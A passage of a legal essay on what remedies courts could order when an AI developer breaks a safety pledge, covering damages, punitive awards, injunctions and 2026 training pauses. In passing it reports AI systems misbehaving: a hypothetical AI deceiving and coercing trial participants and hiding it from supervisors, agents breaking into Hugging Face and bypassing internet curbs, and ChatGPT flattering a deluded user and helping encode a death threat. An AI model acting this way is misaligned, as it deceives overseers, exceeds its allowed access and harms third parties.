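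English law is more generous to a customer who has lost nothing. In *ParkingEye v. Beavis* (2015), a driver overstayed by 56 minutes in a free parking lot and refused to pay an £85 charge. The overstay cost the operator nothing, but the UK Supreme Court enforced the charge because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available. A bank also has a legitimate interest in a promised safeguard, even if it never loses money because the safeguard is missing.

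### Pricing one promise among many

Most subscribers have no negotiated contract, so their most likely claim is for the price premium. If 5% of the $20 monthly subscription price reflected the safety promise, each subscriber overpaid by $1 a month, and the 10 million subscribers together overpaid by $120 million a year. The 5% is also an assumption; the total would be $24 million at 1% and $240 million at 10%.

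The $120 million overpayment exceeds the $100 million expected loss, but the two figures measure different things. The subscribers' own share of the danger is worth only about $3.3 million (10 million people at 33 cents each), so they would have paid 36 times the value of their own safety. They might have done so because they care about other people or prefer a responsible company. The developer's expert would say the 5% must be too high. If the danger were ten times greater but subscribers did not know it, the overpayment would still be $120 million.

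To find the real percentage, economists can compare the prices of products that carry a claim with those of similar products that do not, using statistical methods to adjust for brand, size and other differences. This works for cooking oil, which many companies sell in many shops. It would work badly for frontier chatbots, because there are few of them, several have cost about $20 a month, and they differ in much more than their safety pledges.

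The alternative is conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary products with different features and prices. If people are equally likely to choose a $20 chatbot with a certain safeguard and a $19 chatbot without it, the safeguard is worth about $1 to them. But a feature's value to buyers may differ from its effect on the price, which also depends on costs and competition.

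That difference was part of the reason a judge refused in 2015 to let a group of e-cigarette buyers in California sue the manufacturer NJOY as a class. The buyers said NJOY had misled them about the safety of its products, but the conjoint survey their expert proposed would have measured only what buyers were willing to pay. Later experts have tried to solve this problem by using real market prices in their surveys. In *Lytle v. Nutramax* (2024), the Ninth Circuit approved a class of pet owners whose expert had designed a conjoint survey but not yet carried it out.

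A survey also has to measure the value of the specific promise the developer broke. The Supreme Court held in *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013) that a class's damages model must measure only the harm caused by the wrong the class is suing over. If the developer kept nine of its ten safeguards, a survey that measured the value of "safe AI" as a whole would overstate the loss. Buyers who sued over Wesson cooking oil had a similar problem. One expert estimated the premium for the label "100% Natural", and another used a survey to estimate how much of that premium came from a belief that the oil contained no genetically modified ingredients.

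Researchers have used conjoint surveys to price some features of AI products. König, Wurster and Siewert reported in 2022 that German consumers would pay more for an AI assistant that could explain itself, but not for one that used less energy. It is unclear whether anyone has priced a developer's pledge to prevent a catastrophe. Such a survey might not be reliable, because people are bad at adjusting what they would pay to fit the size of a danger. In an American study, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

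### A dollar for the violation

A plaintiff who cannot prove any of these sums can ask for nominal damages, usually $1. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), a public college in Georgia had stopped a student from speaking about his religion in its free speech zone, although he had a permit. The college dropped its policy after he sued, so he no longer needed an injunction. Eight justices held that he could continue the case for nominal damages, because even $1 provides some redress for a completed violation of a legal right.

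The Court relied on the long history of such awards. Without them, it reasoned, courts would protect small economic rights better than important rights that are hard to value. This reasoning suits a promise of safety, which is also important and hard to value.

But *Uzuegbunam* settles only redressability, and the plaintiff still needs an injury and a cause of action. A second student, Joseph Bradford, had decided not to speak after seeing what happened to Uzuegbunam, and the U.S. Supreme Court left the trial judge to decide whether he had suffered a completed injury. The resident has a weaker case than Bradford because the developer made her no promise. The bank had a contract, but in the Seventh Circuit it would still have to show a factual harm.

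A claim for $1 may also end early. Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that a defendant should be able to accept a judgment for nominal damages and end the case without a ruling on what it did. A developer might want to do this, because paying $1 before handing over its internal documents would avoid most of the bad publicity. Ramakrishnan cites research in which harm to companies' reputations from litigation deterred them more than the money they lost.

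### Taking the developer's gain

Disgorgement depends on what the developer gained, so the court does not have to value safety. But the developer will say it gained only the $5 million it saved by leaving out the safeguard. If the safeguard would have delayed the model's release, the plaintiff will also claim the profit from releasing early. She is unlikely to get the full $2.4 billion in revenue, because the developer had costs and most subscribers were paying for a chatbot that worked.

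Courts seldom order disgorgement for a breach of contract. The Supreme Court did so in *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), after Nebraska had knowingly risked taking more river water than an agreement between the states allowed. Nebraska had to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's losses and another $1.8 million in disgorgement because the water was worth more to Nebraska's farmers than to Kansas's. A developer that deliberately drops a safeguard to save money behaves similarly.

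Unlike the state, private plaintiffs cannot demand a developer's profits under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets them recover only money or property in which they have an interest. An order to give up exactly what the developer saved is also a weak deterrent, because it leaves the developer no worse off than if it had kept its promise.

### Medical monitoring and lost chances

Medical monitoring is one of two doctrines in injury law that come closer to compensating people for risk itself. It lets people exposed to a toxic substance recover the cost of regular tests. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), people living beside a California landfill had drunk well water contaminated by chemicals from a Firestone tire plant. The plant had sent the waste to the landfill to save money, in breach of company policy. California's supreme court held that healthy people can recover the cost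 of monitoring if their exposure makes it reasonably necessary, even if they will probably never get cancer.

*Potter* resembles a broken safety pledge in that a company had broken its own safety rules and nobody had yet become ill. It differs because the neighbors had swallowed the chemicals, while nothing from the AI model has entered the resident's body and no doctor can test her for a missing safeguard. The nearest equivalent to medical monitoring would be disease surveillance for the whole population, which governments usually pay for. Some states also reject medical monitoring claims by people with no present injury. In 1997, the US Supreme Court rejected such a claim under a federal law on workplace injuries, although the plaintiff's railroad job had covered him in asbestos dust.

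*Potter* also held that the neighbors could recover for their fear of cancer only if they would more likely than not develop it, or if Firestone had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Either way, a plaintiff had to have been exposed to the toxic substance. The resident may well be frightened, but she could not recover for fear alone.

Under the loss-of-chance doctrine, courts compensate patients for a lower probability of recovery. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer in time, and he died. The jury found that the doctor's negligence had destroyed the man's 37.5% chance of survival. It valued the losses from his death at $875,000, so his family received 37.5% of that sum, or $328,125.

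This calculation gives the resident's 33 cents, which is one 30-millionth of $10 million. But the Massachusetts patient had died, and the court limited its ruling to medical malpractice without deciding whether a patient can sue before the final harm occurs. Indiana's supreme court went further in *Alexander v. Scheid* (2000) and let a woman sue while her lung cancer was in remission. She had already suffered physical harm from the delay in her diagnosis, however, and her doctor had owed her a personal duty of care.

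A practical reason for waiting until someone is hurt is to avoid making the developer pay twice for the same danger. If every resident could collect 33 cents for the year's danger, the developer would pay $100 million whether or not the catastrophe occurred, and it would pay again if the victims could then claim their full losses. A court would have to choose between small payments for the risk and large payments for the harm. Both cost the developer the same on average, because a 1-in-10,000 chance of paying $1 trillion has an expected cost of $100 million, but the developer could not actually pay $1 trillion.

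### Why a developer that cannot pay takes too little care

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. If a company spends *x* on care, an accident causing a loss *L* has probability *p(x)*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. But a company with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, can lose only *y*. If it cares only about its expected costs, it minimizes *x + p(x)y* and spends too little on care.

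Suppose the invented developer has assets of $10 billion. The safeguard costs $5 million and prevents $100 million in expected losses, so the developer ought to install it. But it reduces the developer's own expected losses by only $1 million, which is 1/10,000 of its assets. At that ratio, the developer would need assets of more than $50 billion before the safeguard saved it more than it cost.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a careful company owes nothing even if an accident happens. Suppose the total chance of a catastrophe is 6 in 10,000 without the safeguard and 5 in 10,000 with it. By spending $5 million on the safeguard, a developer would avoid an expected liability of $6 million (6/10,000 of $10 billion), so it would install the safeguard. This depends on a court holding a careless developer liable for the whole catastrophe, although most of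 the danger would have existed even with the safeguard.

Insurance can help, but only to a limited extent. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimated that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, or 2% of the loss in the hypothetical catastrophe. Shavell warned that compulsory insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer cannot check its precautions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) also lists the ability to assess how likely and how severe a loss is among the conditions for insuring a risk, and a court would need the same information.

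Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that inability to pay is the main reason AI developers take too little care. He thinks competition for customers and overconfident founders matter more. He found that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company could almost certainly pay $20 billion, although several start-ups probably could not. His figures are from 2025, and some of the start-ups have since grown much larger. He also tested only a $20 billion liability, and a $1 trillion liability would exceed the net assets of even the richest company on his list.

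### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still can. When a model causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the victims would receive punitive damages that reflect the larger danger. Courts normally award punitive damages in addition to compensation, to punish and deter.

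In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

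Weil would not award this money for every injury. The amount would depend on how much the precautions that would have protected the victim would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. Otherwise, as Weil has acknowledged, a developer could fix whatever caused the small accidents, avoid the lawsuits and leave the larger danger in place.

Under this proposal, the developer in the invented example still pays nothing, because punitive damages require a plaintiff with her own claim, and nobody has been hurt. Weil concedes that his approach works badly if near misses are unlikely. If a safeguard against biological weapons is missing, for example, a serious attack may come without an earlier near miss. Rarer near misses also require larger awards to deter developers. If only one in ten deployments like the clinical trial led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion for the developer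 to face an expected cost of $2 billion. An award that large could bankrupt many developers.

The proposal suits the attack on Hugging Face better, because that company was a real victim. If, to use invented numbers, it proved $5 million in losses and a jury put the chance of the same conduct causing a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, Weil's method would allow up to $100 million on top of the $5 million.

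The Constitution is a serious obstacle to large punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards far above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1. He replies that some precedents support high ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 in actual losses, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage.

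In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court said that the potential harm considered in setting punitive damages means potential harm to the plaintiff, and that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the victims of the catastrophe Weil describes would be outside the lawsuit. A legislature could authorize punitive damages for that risk, which would answer the objection that judges had invented them, but it could not remove the constitutional limit.

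Punitive damages also usually require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. A broken safety pledge may be an exception. A jury could reasonably find a developer reckless if its own tests showed that a model was dangerous and it knowingly left out a safeguard that its framework required. Ramakrishnan likewise suggests that punitive damages may be appropriate when a developer releases a model knowing there is a highly significant risk that it will malfunction.

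The jury would still need to estimate the probability of the possible loss. If that loss is $1 trillion, raising the estimate by a tenth of a percentage point adds $1 billion to the award, so two juries could hear the same evidence and reach awards that differ by billions of dollars. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects the estimates to be so erratic that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because the jury has already seen how the system failed. That is a fair reply, though one failure may reveal little about the chance of a much larger one.

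Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its catastrophic risk. Officials would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster and survey experts about its probability, paying them in a way that rewards honest answers. If the experts agreed with the invented figures, leaving out the safeguard would add $100 million to the developer's fee, twenty times what the safeguard costs. The government could collect the fee without finding an injured plaintiff. But Congress would have to create the program, and the fee would depend on the danger, not on what the developer had promised.

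## Whether a court can stop or delay a deployment

Unlike damages or fees, an injunction can restore a missing safeguard. A judge can order the hypothetical developer to reinstate it without knowing what ten expected deaths are worth or who should receive the money. The order also works against a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe, and it gives people what they were promised.

Judges grant injunctions sparingly, partly because they can punish disobedience with fines or jail, and partly because plaintiffs often ask for the order before trial, when the judge has seen little evidence. A judge who overestimates the danger may keep a useful product from millions of people for a year or more.

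### What a federal court asks for

Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), proof that a developer broke its pledge does not by itself entitle anyone to an injunction. A jury had found that eBay infringed a patent, but the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wins at trial must still show that she has an irreparable injury, that money cannot make up for it, that the balance of hardships favors an injunction, and that the injunction would not harm the public interest. The Court rejected the appeals court's view that an injunction should follow almost automatically.

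*Winter v. NRDC* (2008) set a similar test for preliminary injunctions, which last until judgment. Environmental groups feared that Navy sonar exercises off California would injure whales, and the lower courts had restricted the exercises because such harm was possible. The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely. It added that the Navy's need for realistic training would outweigh even a likely injury to the whales.

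Suppose a subscriber asks a federal judge to halt deployment of the hypothetical developer's model until trial. She first has to show that she will probably win. If she has a cause of action, the pledge named the safeguard, and the developer plainly left it out, this may be the easiest requirement for her to meet.

The subscriber would find it much harder to show that irreparable harm is likely. Nobody could repair the damage from an engineered pandemic, but the missing safeguard raises the chance of one by only 1 in 10,000, and her own chance of dying by 1 in 30 million. No judge would find harm likely on either figure. She could much more easily prove that she overpaid for her subscription, but a refund would repair that harm.

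Vermont Superior Court's *Entry Regarding Motion* (2026) concerns Seth Brunell's request for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from changing its software. He believed the change would destroy four autonomous beings inside it. The judge refused within a day because Brunell could not sue on behalf of the beings, if they existed, and his own loss appeared to be disrupted income, which money could replace. The subscriber's claim is far more conventional, but she would also rely mostly on harm to others.

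The balance of hardships depends on what she asks for. Withdrawing the model could cost the developer up to $200 million a month, while restoring the safeguard would cost $5 million for the year. The public interest includes both the danger to the other residents and the model's benefits. A developer that supplies the armed forces would probably ask an officer to testify, since the Court in *Winter* gave great weight to what Navy officers said about training.

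Justice Ginsburg noted in dissent that courts had sometimes accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff was very likely to win. The Ninth Circuit still uses a sliding scale, under which a plaintiff who raises serious questions about the merits can get an injunction if the hardships tip sharply in her favor. But she must also show that irreparable harm is likely, so the scale does not help with the subscriber's main problem.

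### The older power to prevent a wrong

Courts have long been able to issue orders to prevent a wrong before it happens. Lawyers call such an order *quia timet* ("because he fears"). In *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), an English paper manufacturer sued because he feared that a heap of chemical waste upstream would poison the river water he used. The judge required proof of imminent danger and very substantial damage. He dismissed the case partly because the manufacturer could sue again if the danger came closer. Waiting is sensible with a waste heap, which someone can watch, but a terrorist who gets help from a model may give no warning.

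American courts have a similar doctrine called anticipatory nuisance, which usually requires the harm to be highly probable or nearly certain. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous waste landfill above an abandoned coal mine and dig up the waste. State regulators had approved the site and the waste had not yet injured the villagers, but there was evidence that the ground would sink and let chemicals escape.

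Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought the usual threshold was too strict. He argued that a court should require a smaller chance of harm when the harm would be more severe. A plaintiff suing an AI developer needs this rule, but no other justice joined Ryan's opinion. The developer would also point out that a model without a safeguard against biological weapons becomes dangerous only if a criminal misuses it, whereas the landfill could become dangerous through gravity alone.

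### A small chance of an unlimited loss

In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) asked how far a judge should take Ryan's idea if the possible loss has no limit. He examined the lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, which courts had dismissed without deciding whether the machine was dangerous. He found that courts often issue orders against a mere risk in domestic violence and trade secret cases but rarely do so elsewhere. One reason is that judges are better at resolving doubts about the law than doubts about future facts. Another is that police and regulators usually deal with dangerous conduct first.

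His best precedent is *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946). A railroad wanted to stop a mining company from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above its track. The trial judge refused, because a landslide would kill people only if a train happened to be passing. The Sixth Circuit reversed, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

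That sentence cannot be literally true, since every railroad puts human life at some risk. The trial judge had also found that the ground would possibly, and even probably, slip, so the danger was much more likely than the one in the invented example. Still, the Sixth Circuit ordered a company to stop profitable work because of a disaster that the court accepted might well never happen.

Johnson then tried to decide the collider case by multiplying the probability of disaster by the loss. The physicists had reported "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which can support either result depending on the probability it implies. If the end of the world counts as an infinite loss, the expected loss is zero when the probability is zero but infinite when it is one in a trillion.

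Putting a finite value on the loss did not help much. Richard Posner, a federal judge, had calculated that an older collider on Long Island would do $100 million more harm than good over ten years, after allowing for a one-in-a-million chance that it would end human life. Johnson raised Posner's guess at the yearly benefits from $250 million to $350 million and cut the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. With those changes, the collider had a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

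Infinite losses create another problem in AI cases because both sides can claim them. The developer could say that its model might help prevent a natural pandemic, or that delay might let a more reckless rival take the lead. A judge who accepted both claims would have no way to compare the losses.

For a limited catastrophe, the judge can more usefully ask how likely the event must be before a particular order is worth its cost. At the earlier figure of $1 trillion for 100,000 deaths, a $5 million safeguard is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the event by more than 1 in 200,000. Stopping the model for a year, at a cost of up to $2.4 billion, is worthwhile only if it reduces that chance by more than about 1 in 400. If one expert puts the added chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, both estimates justify restoring the safeguard and neither justifies stopping the model for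 a year. The judge can order the safeguard restored without deciding which expert is right, unless one of them says the added risk is practically zero.

Johnson himself gave up on the arithmetic and proposed that judges, who cannot check the physics, examine whether groupthink, ambition or weak theory might have misled the people who vouch for it. He complained that every major safety paper on either collider had ties to the laboratories, and that four physicists had called a 1-in-5,000 risk of destroying the Earth "comfortable". He thought courts would abandon the rule of law if they refused to hear such cases, but that objectors could halt any sufficiently complicated project if courts always chose caution.

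His method suits a broken safety pledge better than it suited the collider. AI developers often test their own models and decide whether the results are good enough, with billions of dollars at stake. A judge can also compare the decision to release with what the same company said was necessary before it had a release date to meet. But *Winter* requires a plaintiff to show that a catastrophe is likely, and evidence of bias shows only that the developer's assurances are less reliable.

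### A named person and a named threat

*Doe v. OpenAI*, the stalking case from San Francisco, is an example of a successful request. The plaintiff's former boyfriend came to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. According to the *Complaint* (2026) that her law firm, Edelson PC, filed on April 9, ChatGPT told him that he was sane and that powerful people were watching him. It also wrote dozens of false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

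OpenAI's automated system deactivated the user's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) alleges that the company upheld that decision on appeal, then reversed it a day later and apologized to him. In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she saw no action. He threatened her in voicemails and sent her family a death threat that ChatGPT had helped him encode. Police arrested him in January 2026 on felony charges that included making bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but in April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

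She asked the judge to make OpenAI block him, check for new accounts, tell her if he tried to return, warn other possible victims and the police, and hand over his chat logs. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give her lawyers the logs by April 17, Bloomberg Government reported. News coverage of the order does not mention the warnings she requested. No account of the May hearing appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether the judge extended the order.

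She had several advantages over someone who fears a pandemic. She feared harm to herself, and the man had already threatened her, so the judge did not have to estimate how many people like him might exist. Blocking one account is almost no burden on OpenAI, and the company had already suspended it. If a plaintiff would suffer great harm without an order, California courts also accept a weaker showing that she is likely to win, though they expect more than a bare possibility of harm.

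After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would strengthen its system for referring dangerous users to the police. Her lawyers also cited this pledge to argue that warning the police would be no great burden, since OpenAI had already said it would do such things. She did not claim that OpenAI had broken a promise to her. A plaintiff in a case about a missing safeguard could make the same argument even if the pledge gave her no right to sue.

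The order also shows that emergency relief can affect people who are not in court. OpenAI objected that the order might violate the user's right to free speech, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, agreed that the order raised serious concerns, because the user had no chance to speak at the hearing. OpenAI could have banned him without raising a constitutional problem, but a court order is an act of government. An order that took a chatbot away from 10 million subscribers would raise a much broader version of this objection.

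Her lawsuit also seeks changes for all ChatGPT users. She wants OpenAI to stop offering therapy through ChatGPT and to add safeguards against reinforcing delusions, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. These requests resemble a demand for a missing safeguard, but the emergency order did not include them.

### When the state asks for the order

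A public enforcer in California does not have to meet the *Winter* test. Section 17203 of the Business and Professions Code lets a court stop anyone who engages, has engaged or "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so prosecutors can sue before a release. The state also benefits from *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), in which a county wanted to stop a company from accepting hazardous waste, allegedly in violation of the company's permit.

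The California Supreme Court held that if a government sues under a law that specifically provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that an injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm. The judge then compares the actual harm to each side.

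If California showed that a developer had probably misdescribed its safeguards, it would not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely. The developer would have to explain why obeying a court order would be so damaging, which would be hard if the order only required a $5 million safeguard. If the order stopped a model that brings in $200 million a month, the developer would have a stronger argument, and the state would need evidence of the danger. The state can only seek a civil penalty under SB 53, so it may need to sue under the Unfair Competition Law to use the presumption.

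A California court can order a technology company to change how it does business, even when the company says the change would do it severe harm. In 2020, a state appeals court applied *IT Corp.* and upheld an order that Uber and Lyft stop treating their drivers as independent contractors. Less than two weeks later, voters approved a measure that exempted the companies from the rule behind the order.

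The order still has to match the violation. A developer that has only deceived the public may be able to comply by correcting its statements, so California will probably have to rely on its nuisance claim to change how OpenAI tests its models.

In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, must meet the ordinary four-part test for a preliminary injunction unless Congress clearly says otherwise. But Congress can lower the threshold for harm. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), a company was dumping mine waste into Lake Superior, and fibers resembling asbestos had reached a city's drinking water. The Eighth Circuit could not say that anyone would probably become ill, but it still required the company to stop because the statute covered pollution that endangered health. The court gave the company reasonable time to find another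 site.

### What an order could say

In federal court, an injunction must describe what it requires in reasonable detail and may not simply refer to another document. A judge therefore cannot just order a developer to obey its safety framework, but has to turn the promise into instructions an engineer could follow.

Compliance is easiest to check when a court orders a developer to withhold a model, because anyone can see whether the model is on sale. But the judge has to define the model, or the developer could adjust it slightly and release it under another name. The judge should also say what would end the ban, such as a working safeguard.

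Restoring the safeguard is closer to what the developer promised and costs far less, but an order to "restore the classifier" is too vague, since a developer could comply by switching on a weak one. The judge could require the classifier to block at least as many of a fixed set of dangerous requests as it did before the developer removed it. An independent expert would have to keep the test secret, so that the developer could not train the classifier to pass it, and update it as people found new ways around the blocks.

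A court can also put an auditor inside the company. The 2002 judgment in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code. An auditor at an AI developer could check whether required tests had taken place and report to the judge. This interferes with the business much less than a ban, and it is useful when nobody outside the company knows what the developer did. But if the auditor finds that a safeguard is missing, the court would need to issue another order to restore it.

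Disclosing test results would burden the developer even less. It could give them to the court or a regulator in confidence, since publishing them might help someone build a weapon. If it had to publish them, it might object that the government was forcing it to speak, though courts are more tolerant of orders to disclose plain facts. A plaintiff should also ask early for an order to preserve evidence. In a copyright case in 2025, a judge made OpenAI keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that OpenAI called the order "sweeping" and that the judge stressed it would not last forever. The two sides agreed that October to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve the logs, according to the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S.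 District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

Judges already order changes to AI products when a business sues over its trademark. One judge temporarily barred OpenAI from calling a feature of its Sora video generator "Cameo" and extended the ban by 45 days because she needed more time to decide (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Temporary Ban on ‘Cameo’ Branding Extended in IP Suit*, 2025). In April 2026, another judge barred OpenAI from using the name "io" for AI devices. OpenAI had said in February that it was dropping the name, but the judge questioned whether OpenAI meant it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit*, 2026). OpenAI then asked her to lift the ban, saying it had no plans to use the name (Moreno, *OpenAI Seeks To Overturn Injunction In 'IO' TM Fight*, 2026).

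The use of a name is easier to police than a safeguard. Federal law has also presumed since 2020 that trademark owners who show they will probably win their case will suffer irreparable harm without an injunction. Congress could create the same presumption for a plaintiff who shows that a developer has left out a required safeguard. The plaintiff would still need standing, but the developer would have to prove that the danger was small.

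### Security for the developer's losses

A plaintiff who gets a preliminary injunction in federal court normally has to post security to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. If a judge stopped the hypothetical developer's model for six months, the developer could claim losses of up to $1.2 billion. The true loss would be smaller if many subscribers stayed and used an older model, but few nonprofits could post even $120 million. Security for an order requiring the safeguard for six months would be only $2.5 million.

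Judges can reduce the amount of security, and some require very little from public interest groups. The developer then carries most of the risk of a mistaken order, because it usually cannot recover more than the security. The plaintiff in *Doe* argued that she should pay nothing, since suspending one account would not cost OpenAI money. California does not require security from public bodies that sue, which is another reason a large order is more realistic for the state than for a private plaintiff.

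### Whether the order can protect everyone

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court reviewed nationwide injunctions against the president's restrictions on birthright citizenship. It held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue an injunction broader than needed to give complete relief to the plaintiffs with standing. A developer will cite this case against any plaintiff who wants a court to change a model for all its users.

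But the Court recognized that some orders cannot help the plaintiff without helping other people. It gave the example of a neighbor who plays loud music at night. A judge can protect the person who sued only by having the music turned down, which also helps everyone else on the street. The same is true of a safeguard against biological weapons, because restoring it only on the plaintiff's account would not protect her from a terrorist with a different account.

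How broad a court's order can be depends on the injury. If the plaintiff's only injury is that she overpaid, a refund or an accurate description gives her complete relief, and *CASA* is a strong argument against a broader order. If she has shown that the model endangers her, the order can cover every user who might cause that harm. *CASA* does not bind state courts applying state law, and it did not abolish class actions in federal court.

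### Released models, internal models and the pauses of 2026

A court can still act after a release if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can withdraw it. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update had made the model too flattering. Businesses that have built products on a model would suffer if it disappeared suddenly, so a judge might give them time to switch. If the developer has published the model's weights, other people have copies and an order to withdraw it achieves little. A plaintiff who fears such a release therefore has to sue before the weights are published.

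If a developer uses a model only internally, there is no release for a court to delay. The danger may come from training or testing, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. A court order would have to regulate work inside the laboratory, for example by barring tests with internet access until an expert had checked that the test environment was isolated.

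In 2026, developers stopped some of this work themselves, though they would probably call a court order to do so unworkable. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

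In September, OpenAI said it would pause other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

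These pauses show that a developer can stop one kind of work while the rest of its business continues, and a judge could adapt the wording of OpenAI's announcement. Federal evidence rules generally bar a plaintiff from using a company's later precautions to prove that it was negligent, but they allow such evidence to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes it. If a developer claimed that it could not pause, the plaintiff could therefore offer evidence that it had done so.

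The evidence is weaker for a long halt. The announced training pauses that have ended lasted weeks, and the developers chose when to begin and end them. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. A court that had ordered the pause would need a test for ending it that did not depend on OpenAI's confidence.
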